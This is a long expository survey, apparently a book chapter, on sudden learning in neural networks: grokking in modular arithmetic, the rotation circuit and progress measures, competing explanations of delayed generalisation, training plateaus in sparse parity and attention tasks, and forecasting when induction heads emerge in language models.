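In modular arithmetic, as on a clock, the count starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. There are only 49 such sums, so a learner could memorise them all or work out the rule from some of them and use it to fill in the rest.

Power and colleagues at OpenAI gave problems like this to small transformers with about 400,000 weights. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

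In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the equations. It got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen equations, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

The improvement in this run looks sudden on the usual graph because the time axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, the rise lasts up to nine times as long as the wait before it, so the run is remarkable for its delay rather than the speed of its improvement. Power and colleagues also switched off weight decay in this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like the L2 penalty in the colour networks. With weight decay on, networks needed less than half as much training data as with most other settings.

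The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on 25% to 30% of the equations took 40% to 50% longer to generalise, at the median, for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the median time by five to eight. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. A few operations were too irregular for the networks, which memorised up to 95% of the equations but did not generalise to the rest within the time allowed.

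### How the trained network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a single-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right, but did not generalise until about 10,000 epochs. An epoch here is one training step, because each step used all the training sums.

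The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The speed of rotation is a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which give their positions on the circle.
2. Multiply these together to get the position of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
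3. Score every possible answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies, and give the answer with the highest total.

For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and k = 1, the correct answer is c = 2. The difference a + b − c is then 7, which is one full turn of the circle, so the score is cos(360°) = 1. For c = 3, the difference is 6, or six sevenths of a turn, and the score is 0.62. For c = 5, the score is −0.90.

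One frequency would be enough in principle, but with a modulus of 113 the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five "key frequencies", with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Different wrong answers come close to the right one at each frequency, so none comes close at all five. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

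The evidence for this account is unusually strong because Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's outputs increased its loss a lot. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies is about half the modulus in simple one-layer networks without attention, and far smaller in one-layer transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular frequencies in a trained network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an initial advantage.

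### Progress before the jump

Once they knew what the finished network did, Nanda and colleagues could look for the same calculation in earlier versions of it. They defined two progress measures, which track hidden progress using a network's internals:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except the key frequencies. It falls as the network gets better at adding by rotation.
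- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers, and rises as it comes to depend on rotation.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
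| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A circuit is part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with ones it calculates by rotation, even on sums it already gets right. Its ordinary training and test losses stay flat for 8,000 epochs while this happens. The circuit is a precursor of the later success because it forms first and the network can't succeed without it.

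The network still fails on unseen sums during this phase because memorisation gives the right output for the training sums but, in effect, noise for the others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, explains that the rule's circuit must become strong enough to compete with this noise before accuracy improves. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss drops.

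Later experiments show more exactly how far the circuit's formation precedes high test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers of nearly the same design with a modulus of 97, and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Twenty-nine grokked, which they dated to the first step with 95% test accuracy. Restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before that point, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. But average test accuracy was already 16% at 3,000 steps before that point, compared with 1% for guessing. The circuit was therefore half-formed well before accuracy was near-perfect, but after accuracy had started to climb.

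The same figures show how abrupt grokking is. Test accuracy took about 3,000 steps to rise from 16% to 95%, and the networks reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000. If the rise took about as long in every run, the wait before it was six times as long as the rise in the slowest run but only slightly longer in the fastest.

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the progress measures only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network, and those frequencies differ from one run to another. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Later work on forecasting grokking has looked for signals that don't require the finished network.

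### Why generalisation comes late

There are two main explanations of why a network that already gets every training example right goes on to find the rule, and they focus on different parts of the problem.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe two pressures that remain after a network has memorised its training data. The usual loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, which favours larger outputs, while weight decay favours smaller weights. Together, these pressures strengthen "efficient" circuits, which produce confident outputs from small weights, at the expense of less efficient ones. If the circuit for the rule is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and switch to the rule later.

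They checked this reasoning in a simple simulation, in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers and training adjusted only its strength. The strength was the product of two numbers, so a circuit that started near zero grew very slowly at first, as the colour gates did in the dot-motion networks. Grokking occurred in the simulation when the rule's circuit learned more slowly and was more efficient. The delay vanished when the circuits learned at equal speeds, and test loss never fell when the rule's circuit was less efficient.

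The theory also makes predictions about data. Memorising another example takes more weight, but a rule that already covers the example needs no change. Memorisation should therefore be the more efficient solution for a very small training set, and the rule for a large one, with a critical size in between. Varma and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence when there were more examples. Networks that used the rule did not.
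- They took a network that had mastered modular addition and continued its training on a small part of the same data. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero, although the network had seen no new or contradictory examples. They call this "ungrokking". As the theory predicts, the cut-off was the same whatever the strength of weight decay.
- They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, just above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%, because neither circuit had won.

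Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory because it is a surprising result that Varma and colleagues predicted. The middling networks are weaker evidence, since the theory allows them but doesn't require them.

Some networks, including the original division network, grok without weight decay, which is the main difficulty for the explanation given by Varma and colleagues. They accept that it is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has other built-in tendencies that favour efficient circuits and that weight decay only adds to them.

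Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. It concerns a network's features, which are the patterns in the input that its hidden units respond to. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

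In "lazy" learning, the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a set of fixed features, and training only changes how much each one counts. The network can fit the training examples this way, but it does badly on new ones if the random starting features don't suit the task. In "rich" learning, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves. On this account, a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and learns useful features only later.

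Kumar and colleagues controlled how readily the network's features change with one number, α, which multiplies the network's output. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights fits the training data, so the features hardly change. The weights must change much more when α is small, and the features change from the start. Lowering α shortened the delay in generalisation and eventually eliminated it, including in a copy of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking on modular addition with a modulus of 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The overall size of the weights rose during training, whereas explanations based on shrinking weights require it to fall.

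These results show that slow feature learning can cause grokking by itself. The efficiency theory can still be right, because it mostly explains why a network ends up with the rule when memorisation would also fit the data, while lazy learning mostly explains why that takes so long. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two explanations in a mathematical analysis of training. The network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards smaller weights while still fitting the training data. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of lazy learning.

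### The dispute over weight size

According to an earlier theory, networks generalise when their weight norm (the overall size of their weights) falls into a suitable range. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used this theory to produce grokking on new kinds of data and to eliminate it in arithmetic. The rising norm that Kumar and colleagues observed is evidence against the theory.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the theory by holding the norm at a chosen value throughout training. The networks grokked at whatever value they chose, even though when they left the norm free, its value at grokking varied by only 1% to 2% across different amounts of training data, which looks like a threshold. Fixing the norm at different values changed only the delay, which grew exponentially with the norm and roughly doubled for each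 extra tenth of the usual norm.

Weight size therefore controls how quickly these networks grok, but the weights don't have to reach a particular size before grokking can happen. This result didn't hold when Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that rescales activity inside the network and so makes the size of many weights matter less.

Other interventions confirm that the delay is not a fixed property of the task. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) lists several, such as amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, or confining hidden activity to the surface of a sphere, which sped up grokking by as much as 6.3 times. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation. This is a fair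 description of the delay in many experiments, but it doesn't explain ungrokking, which starts from a network that has already learned the rule.

### Compression as a sign of grokking

Networks that grok also become simpler, in that their weight matrices (the grids of numbers that connect one layer to the next) come to use fewer independent directions. A common measure of this is the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the matrix's normalised singular values, and equals 10 for a matrix that uses ten directions equally. Effective rank falls at around the time that test accuracy rises, so some researchers have proposed that a pressure towards simpler solutions causes grokking.

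Mehendale and Chopra tried to establish whether compression or generalisation comes first. All 29 of their successful transformers had memorised the training sums within 250 steps, but some grokked thousands of steps later than others. In each network, the effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and the timing of the two events was closely correlated across runs (r = 0.99). If memorisation triggered compression, the rank should have fallen at about the same step in every run.

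Effective rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before the networks reached 95% test accuracy, but in 28 of the 29 runs, test accuracy had already passed 10% when the fall began. Seven other runs memorised the sums but did not grok in the time allowed. Their effective rank fell by only 15% to 23%, compared with 60% in the successful runs.

Timing alone can't rule out a cause, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced networks to use few directions from the start. To do this, they wrote a weight matrix as the product of two smaller ones, which itself changes the speed of learning. They therefore compared each restricted network with an unrestricted one that had the same product form. If compression drove grokking, the restricted networks should have grokked sooner.

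Forcing the network to compress did not make it grok sooner, so compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. Limiting one matrix to 32 directions barely changed the average time to grok (14,350 steps, compared with 14,100 without the limit), although the solution needs only about 13 directions. Tighter limits made grokking later or less reliable. Limiting the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

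Each condition had only five runs, and their times varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a small speed-up. A network may also need spare directions to find the solution, even if it benefits from discarding them later. But the experiment is strong evidence against the simple idea that low rank causes the jump.

Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether a measure of how closely a network's weights resemble pure waves could warn of grokking. The measure rose before grokking in nearly every successful transformer, but it also rose in all seven unsuccessful ones. Some of those seven might have grokked with more training, so they are not conclusive. The measure failed more clearly in five networks of a simpler design trained on random answers. It rose in all five, although they had no rule to find.

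### How grokking differs from human rule discovery

In both grokking and the human experiments, performance improves after a long wait. In grokking, however, the network already performs perfectly on the practised items, and only its performance on unseen items jumps. In the experiments with cards, striped patches and moving dots, people got many trials of the practised task wrong before their performance on it jumped.

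People and grokking networks also change under different conditions. In Bower and Trabasso's theory, people look for a new rule only after an error. A grokking network's weights keep changing even after it makes no more errors on its training examples.

A closer human counterpart would be someone who memorised the answers to a set of examples, kept practising them without a mistake, and then suddenly became able to answer new ones. In the experiment with rings of pictures, the people who memorised answers took the tests only at the end of training, so their results can't show whether more practice would have helped. The overtrained mice are the nearest case so far, although it is unknown whether they improved suddenly.

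The network learns more like people do when it has plenty of data. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared and both fell sharply together after a delay. The network then improves on practised and new items at once, as people do when they find a rule. Such plateaus, without memorisation first, are common in other tasks.

### Grokking outside small arithmetic tasks

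Researchers can produce grokking in many settings by choosing the conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues induced it on images, text and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. Grokking therefore doesn't require a transformer or modular arithmetic, but these studies mostly demonstrate that it can happen and don't show how often it does in ordinary training.

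Language-model pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is a harder case. The model sees most of its text only once, so it has no fixed set of examples to memorise and revisit. It also learns many skills at once, and the data for one may help with another. Varma and colleagues' theory predicts a sharp jump only when there is nothing between memorising and the full rule. The researchers expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

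In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low, and measured generalisation with standard tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They report "local" grokking, in which the model memorises different groups of text at different times and later improves on related test questions. They found no single jump across the whole model.

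The researchers' method could have produced much of this pattern. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right. Accuracy on each group therefore has to reach 100% at that checkpoint, just as a backward learning curve has to rise at the criterion. With only ten checkpoints, even a slow improvement would look steep. The delay between text and questions is more informative than the jump, but it depends on how well the researchers matched the questions to the text.

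Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor generalisation without test questions. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, and the routes for different texts became more alike while the loss on those texts stayed flat. This is a plausible sign of hidden progress, but two quantities that both change steadily over ten checkpoints will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated.

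Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li's group fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. Their study used much smaller models (35 to 130 million weights) and tested them every 100 steps without fine-tuning. Each question paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", and the model had to give the grammatical one a higher probability.

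They divided the questions by whether the key phrase from either sentence, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", had appeared word for word in the training text. In five types of grammar, the model with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on seen phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unseen ones. A sixth type showed no delay. Loss on the training text fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the model learned any of these patterns.

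This delay is much weaker than classic grokking. The models began to improve on the unfamiliar phrases before they had mastered the familiar ones, and the lag was at most 900 steps, compared with hundreds of thousands in the division task. The researchers also chose the five types from 67, partly because they could measure a transition in them. Muckatira and colleagues did not get the same delay when they divided the questions at random, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first without memorising any phrases.

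## Training plateaus that end suddenly

When every training step uses newly generated random examples, a network has no fixed set to memorise. Its training and test losses are then practically the same, and both can stay flat for a long time before dropping together. These plateaus must have a different cause from the delay in grokking.

### Sparse parity

The standard example is sparse parity, the kind of odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud's team used to test the quantization model. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on strings of random bits, only a few of which affected the answer. In one version, the answer depended on whether three of the 50 bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Nothing in the input marked those three bits, and there are 19,600 ways to choose three from 50.

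Knowing only some of the hidden bits does not improve accuracy. Suppose bits 7, 19 and 33 decide the answer, and a learner has found only the first two. If both are 1, the answer is even when bit 33 is 0 and odd when it is 1. Bit 33 is 0 half the time, so the learner gets 50% right. The same is true for every other combination of bits 7 and 19, and for any wrong set of three bits. On Trabasso and Bower's four-category cards, by contrast, knowing one of the two rules improved accuracy.

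Barak's team tried 15 network designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden bits. All of them could learn the task, and in almost all of them the error stayed on a long plateau and then dropped rapidly. In some wide networks whose units raised their inputs to a power, the error instead fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

### Growth during the plateau

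Gradient descent can make progress on sparse parity while accuracy is still at 50%. This is easiest to see if each bit is +1 or −1, so that the correct answer y is the product of the three hidden bits. Barak and colleagues analysed a network that divides the input into three groups, each containing one hidden bit. It computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums together. For a bit x in the first group, the average push on its weight is the average of

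y · x · (second sum) · (third sum)

If x is irrelevant, this average is zero, because x is +1 as often as −1 whatever the other bits are. If x is the hidden bit, the average equals the product of the other two hidden bits' weights. When all three of these weights have the same value v, they grow according to

dv/dt = v², so v(t) = v₀/(1 − v₀t)

Growth speeds up as the weights get larger, much as it did for the multiplied weights and gates in the dot-motion networks. Suppose each group has 100 bits and every weight starts at 1. The 99 irrelevant bits in a group add up to a random number that is typically about 10 in size, which drowns out the hidden bit until its weight is about as large. The formulas then give these values:

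| Time | Weight on each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 52% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 30 | over 99% |

By time 0.75, the weights on the hidden bits have quadrupled, but accuracy has risen by only about two percentage points. Barak and colleagues proved that, for networks of this kind, the share of training time spent with at least 49% error approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

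Ordinary networks don't have such a structure, but a weaker version of the same effect can occur. The average gradient is slightly larger for the hidden bits than for the others, and the difference adds up over many steps. The proof that this leads to success in ordinary networks covers only special starting weights and very large batches, but the experiments suggest that it happens more widely. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew throughout the plateau, and it grew differently when the researchers trained a network on random answers.

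### Evidence against random search

A network could also produce a plateau and a jump by trying combinations of bits at random until it found the right one, like the learners in Bower and Trabasso's theory. Some runs would then succeed almost immediately, and the others would take varying amounts of time by chance.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against a random search. None of their million runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they received different random examples, so the starting weights largely determined the length of the plateau. A random search should also get faster as a network gets much wider, because more units can try more combinations at once, but learning time stopped falling beyond a certain width.

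### Attention in a one-layer transformer

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for hidden progress in transformers. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. For each position, it computes scores that set how much information to take from that position and each earlier one.

Their main task was the moving-window sum. The input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the sum of the current number and the one before it, modulo 17. For example, 5, 14, 9 becomes 5, 2, 6. As in sparse parity, partial information doesn't help. Knowing only one of the two numbers allows at most one correct answer in 16 on average, the same as knowing neither.

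The transformer had one layer and one attention calculation, and it received 256 new sequences at each step. To solve the task, it needs high attention scores between each output and the one or two numbers that determine it. Gopalani and Hu measured its progress towards this pattern with

APM = Σ_Ω |Aᵢⱼ| / Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

Here Aᵢⱼ is the score that links position i to position j. The top sum covers only Ω, the set of correct links, and the bottom sum covers all links. A value of 0.8 means 80% of the total attention is on the correct positions.

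This attention progress measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, more gradually than accuracy did. It increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed. Like the progress measures for grokking, it requires researchers to know the solution in advance, because they have to specify Ω.

### What networks do on the plateau

A network on a plateau has often learned the easy part of its task. In the moving-window task, the transformer soon copied the first number correctly while still failing on the other 15 outputs. When Gopalani and Hu trained transformers on addition, the models first learned whether the sum had an extra leading digit. Those trained to rearrange a sequence first produced the right items in the wrong order.

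The pattern is similar in a larger network. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer model to fill in missing entries in grids of numbers. Until about step 15,000, it copied the visible entries and gave 0 for the missing ones. Its loss then dropped sharply as it began to calculate the missing values.

In some tasks, the partial solution determines the exact loss at the plateau. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) gave transformers codes that each had K possible answers, along with a second code that identified the correct one. A network that ignores the second code and assigns equal probability to the K answers has a loss of ln K, or 3.0 for 20 answers. Loss fell to within a few per cent of this value in a few hundred steps and stayed there for thousands. The networks saw a fixed set of examples repeatedly, so these runs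 don't rule out memorisation as completely as the others do.

Sahasrabudhe also found that the second code began to affect the outputs about halfway through the wait. Part of this lead comes from the choice of thresholds, because detecting the effect required a change in loss of only 0.1, while the wait ended only when the loss had fallen by half.

The moving-window transformer's outputs also became repetitive, with roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs identical within about 50 steps. Its internal representations collapsed at the same time, meaning that the lists of numbers representing different output positions pointed in almost the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, reached about 0.95. Both the repetition and the collapse faded as attention improved.

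Early in training, the transformer used only a few distinct numbers in its answers to a running-total task, even though neighbouring correct answers always differed. Repetition in the training data therefore doesn't explain the repetitive outputs. Gopalani and Hu suggest that such outputs are easier to learn. Consistent with this, the loss didn't plateau on a task that required the same output at every position.

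### Changing attention changes the plateau

To test whether slow attention learning causes the plateau, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention scores during training. When they multiplied the scores on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the network learned sooner, and similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau, the repetition and the collapse.

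They also gave new networks some parts from a fully trained one. With the trained attention and input representations in place, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a significant plateau. Supplying the trained layers that come after attention did not remove the plateau.

These experiments are strong evidence that learning where to direct attention is the bottleneck in this task. They don't show whether repetition and collapse also contribute to the delay, because changing attention changed both of those too. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

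In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected this result to sparse parity. They trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. Loss on different output bits dropped at different times. In one drop they examined, two attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) went from scoring the input bits almost equally to favoring the three correct ones. When the researchers added a bonus to the correct bits' scores, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

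### Signs of the same process in language models

Gopalani and Hu found repetition and collapse early in the training of real language models. They gave 100 science questions to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights and generated eight tokens for each question. Average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training, but rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600. These results show that early repetition and collapse aren't limited to artificial tasks, but they don't show that any particular ability later arrived suddenly.

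Baherwani and colleagues tested specific abilities in Pythia, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, which relies on copying circuits like induction heads. They took the last checkpoint before a model first got an answer right and replaced only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the jump in the probability of the correct answer. They chose the heads for their effect on the same example, which probably makes the recovery look larger. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a jump could have taken up to 1,000 steps. Models that differed only in their random starting weights made the jump at different times, and some of the smaller ones never did.

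Giving a network the correct attention weights doesn't always end a plateau. In the grid experiment, Gopalani and colleagues copied the attention weights from the finished network into the network as it was at step 4,000, long before the drop. Its error on missing entries stayed at about 0.22, compared with 0.014 in the finished network. Later layers may not have been ready to use the information, or the copied weights may not have produced the right attention patterns in an unfinished network. The researchers who worked on Pythia intervened just before the jump, so its other parts were presumably closer to ready.

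### A "ghost" in recurrent networks

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain abrupt learning in recurrent networks, where activity at each moment feeds into the next. In their simplest task, the network has to learn to wait, outputting 0 for a time T and then 1 until time 2T.

They reduced the problem to one number for the network's activity, κ, and one adjustable parameter, r:

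dκ/dt = r + κ²

When r is negative, there are two fixed points, where activity stops changing. They merge at r = 0 and vanish when r is positive. If r is only slightly positive, activity still moves very slowly past the place where they used to be, which researchers call a ghost. The passage takes π/(2√r), so a delay of T requires r* = π²/(4T²). This slowing occurs in the network's activity within a trial, not in its weights during training.

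When r is too large, the error in the delay is T − π/(2√r), which changes steeply near r* but is nearly flat far above it. If training starts at 10r*, the loss is 0.68T. It falls only to 0.50T in the first 90% of the time needed to reach r*, then to zero in the last 10%. In the simulation, the sharp drop came at around step 1,500, and r stayed positive throughout, so the drop didn't require fixed points to appear or vanish.

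In the ghost account, as in the work on parity and attention, gradual internal change can come before a sharp improvement. In the example above, r has covered two thirds of the distance to its target after 90% of the time, while the loss has fallen by only about a quarter. But the slow start has a different cause. A parity network improves very little until it has found all the inputs it has to combine, whereas a network learning to wait already has the form of the solution and improves slightly with each adjustment to its timing.

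The ghost model also has a plateau that never ends. If a training step takes r below a quarter of r*, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. Small changes in r then don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The largest safe step size shrinks with the fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller.

Dinc and colleagues found these no-learning zones in larger networks too. Of 100 networks with 100 units each, 74 learned the waiting task at some point, but 48 were stuck at the end of training. Making their outputs less confident restored a small gradient and let them learn again. Networks with more freedom to change their connections were less likely to get stuck, and on harder memory tasks they combined ghosts with other mechanisms.

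A flat loss curve can come from a network that is about to succeed or from one that has stopped learning. The weights can help tell them apart. They barely move in a no-learning zone, but in a parity puzzle, the weights on the hidden bits that determine the answer keep growing throughout the plateau.

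## Forecasting when a language model will learn to copy

Weights that keep growing during a plateau show that a network is still learning, but they don't show when it will succeed. To forecast a jump, researchers need a signal that appears well before it and doesn't appear in runs without a jump. They have tested such signals most thoroughly on copying, a language model's ability to continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text, because they know which internal structure forms first.

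### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced copying to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The later one, the induction head, uses this record to make token B more probable if B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again.

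One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times. Suppose a model splits the name into "Durs" and "leys" and has just reached "Durs" for the second time. The two heads then work as follows:

1. At the first "leys", the previous-token head has already recorded that the token before it was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions.
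3. The record at the first "leys" matches, so the induction head directs most of its attention there.
4. It copies "leys" from that position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the heads implement a task rule rather than a list of memorised phrases. The rule can also cause mistakes. In the same passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. Once models had induction heads, they became worse at predicting that first "Potter" because they gave too much probability to "Dursley".

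### The bump in the training curve

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models also got better at using earlier text during this period. Before it, their loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 lower for the rest of training.

Overall loss usually doesn't show when a model learns a single skill, but learning to copy produced a visible bump, a short stretch in which loss fell more steeply than before or after. Models with only one layer had no bump and never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

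The window in which a model learns to copy is about as long as the training before it, so the change is less abrupt than it looks on a graph of all of training, where it takes up only 1% or 2%. Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models.

Researchers tested the role of the previous-token head by changing the architecture so that any head could use the previous token directly. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than they had without the change. Part of the delay before models learn to copy therefore comes from lacking information about the previous token, which makes the previous-token head a precursor of copying. The connection between this head and the head that copies can grow slowly. In a two-layer model described in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the connection began to strengthen at about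 step 2,000, but most of the change in copying scores came after step 8,500.

### Predictions from training settings

It is possible to predict roughly when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that the heads began to form after about

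U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. The size of the model made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens were closely correlated (r = 0.986). For each of six combinations of settings, three runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights among other things, also jumped at similar times. But the settings ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step, and over that range the error for a single run can still be sizeable despite a high correlation. The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict which will jump first.

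### Predictions for individual runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so a network couldn't succeed by copying from a fixed number of positions back.

Howe tested each network on repeated random sequences and dated its jump to the point where its copying advantage reached 2 units of loss in two tests in a row. An advantage of 2 makes the right token about seven times as probable. The jumps came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

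The alarm went off when the score of a previous-token head in the first layer passed a fixed threshold. The alarms came in almost the same order as the jumps, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time from alarm to jump was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the jump, and the shortest was 825 steps.

Howe then used 15 of the runs to work out a margin of error and tested it on the other 15. The jumps in those 15 test runs all fell inside their predicted intervals, which were typically 300 steps wide. These forecasts were more precise than guessing the typical time for every run, but the gain was modest in absolute terms because all 30 jumps came within 1,750 steps of each other.

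### Why ranking and lead time belong together

Howe had planned to compare warning signals by rank correlation alone. On that measure, a rule based on training loss tied with the previous-token head at 0.977, though Howe had chosen the rule's best threshold in hindsight. But the loss rule detected jumps that were already under way, with a median lead time of only 50 steps and, at worst, an alarm 25 steps after the jump.

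A useful test of a warning signal has to measure how well the signal ranks runs by when they jump, how far ahead of the jump it comes, and how often it gives a false alarm. An alarm that always went off at the moment of the jump would rank the runs perfectly but give no advance warning. If the alarm instead went off at step 100 of every run, it would give thousands of steps of warning but no information about which run will jump first, and it would also go off in runs that never jump.

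Early signs in behaviour could not replace measurements from inside the networks for forecasting the jump in copying. Copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (rank correlation −0.03).

### False alarms and how Howe fixed them

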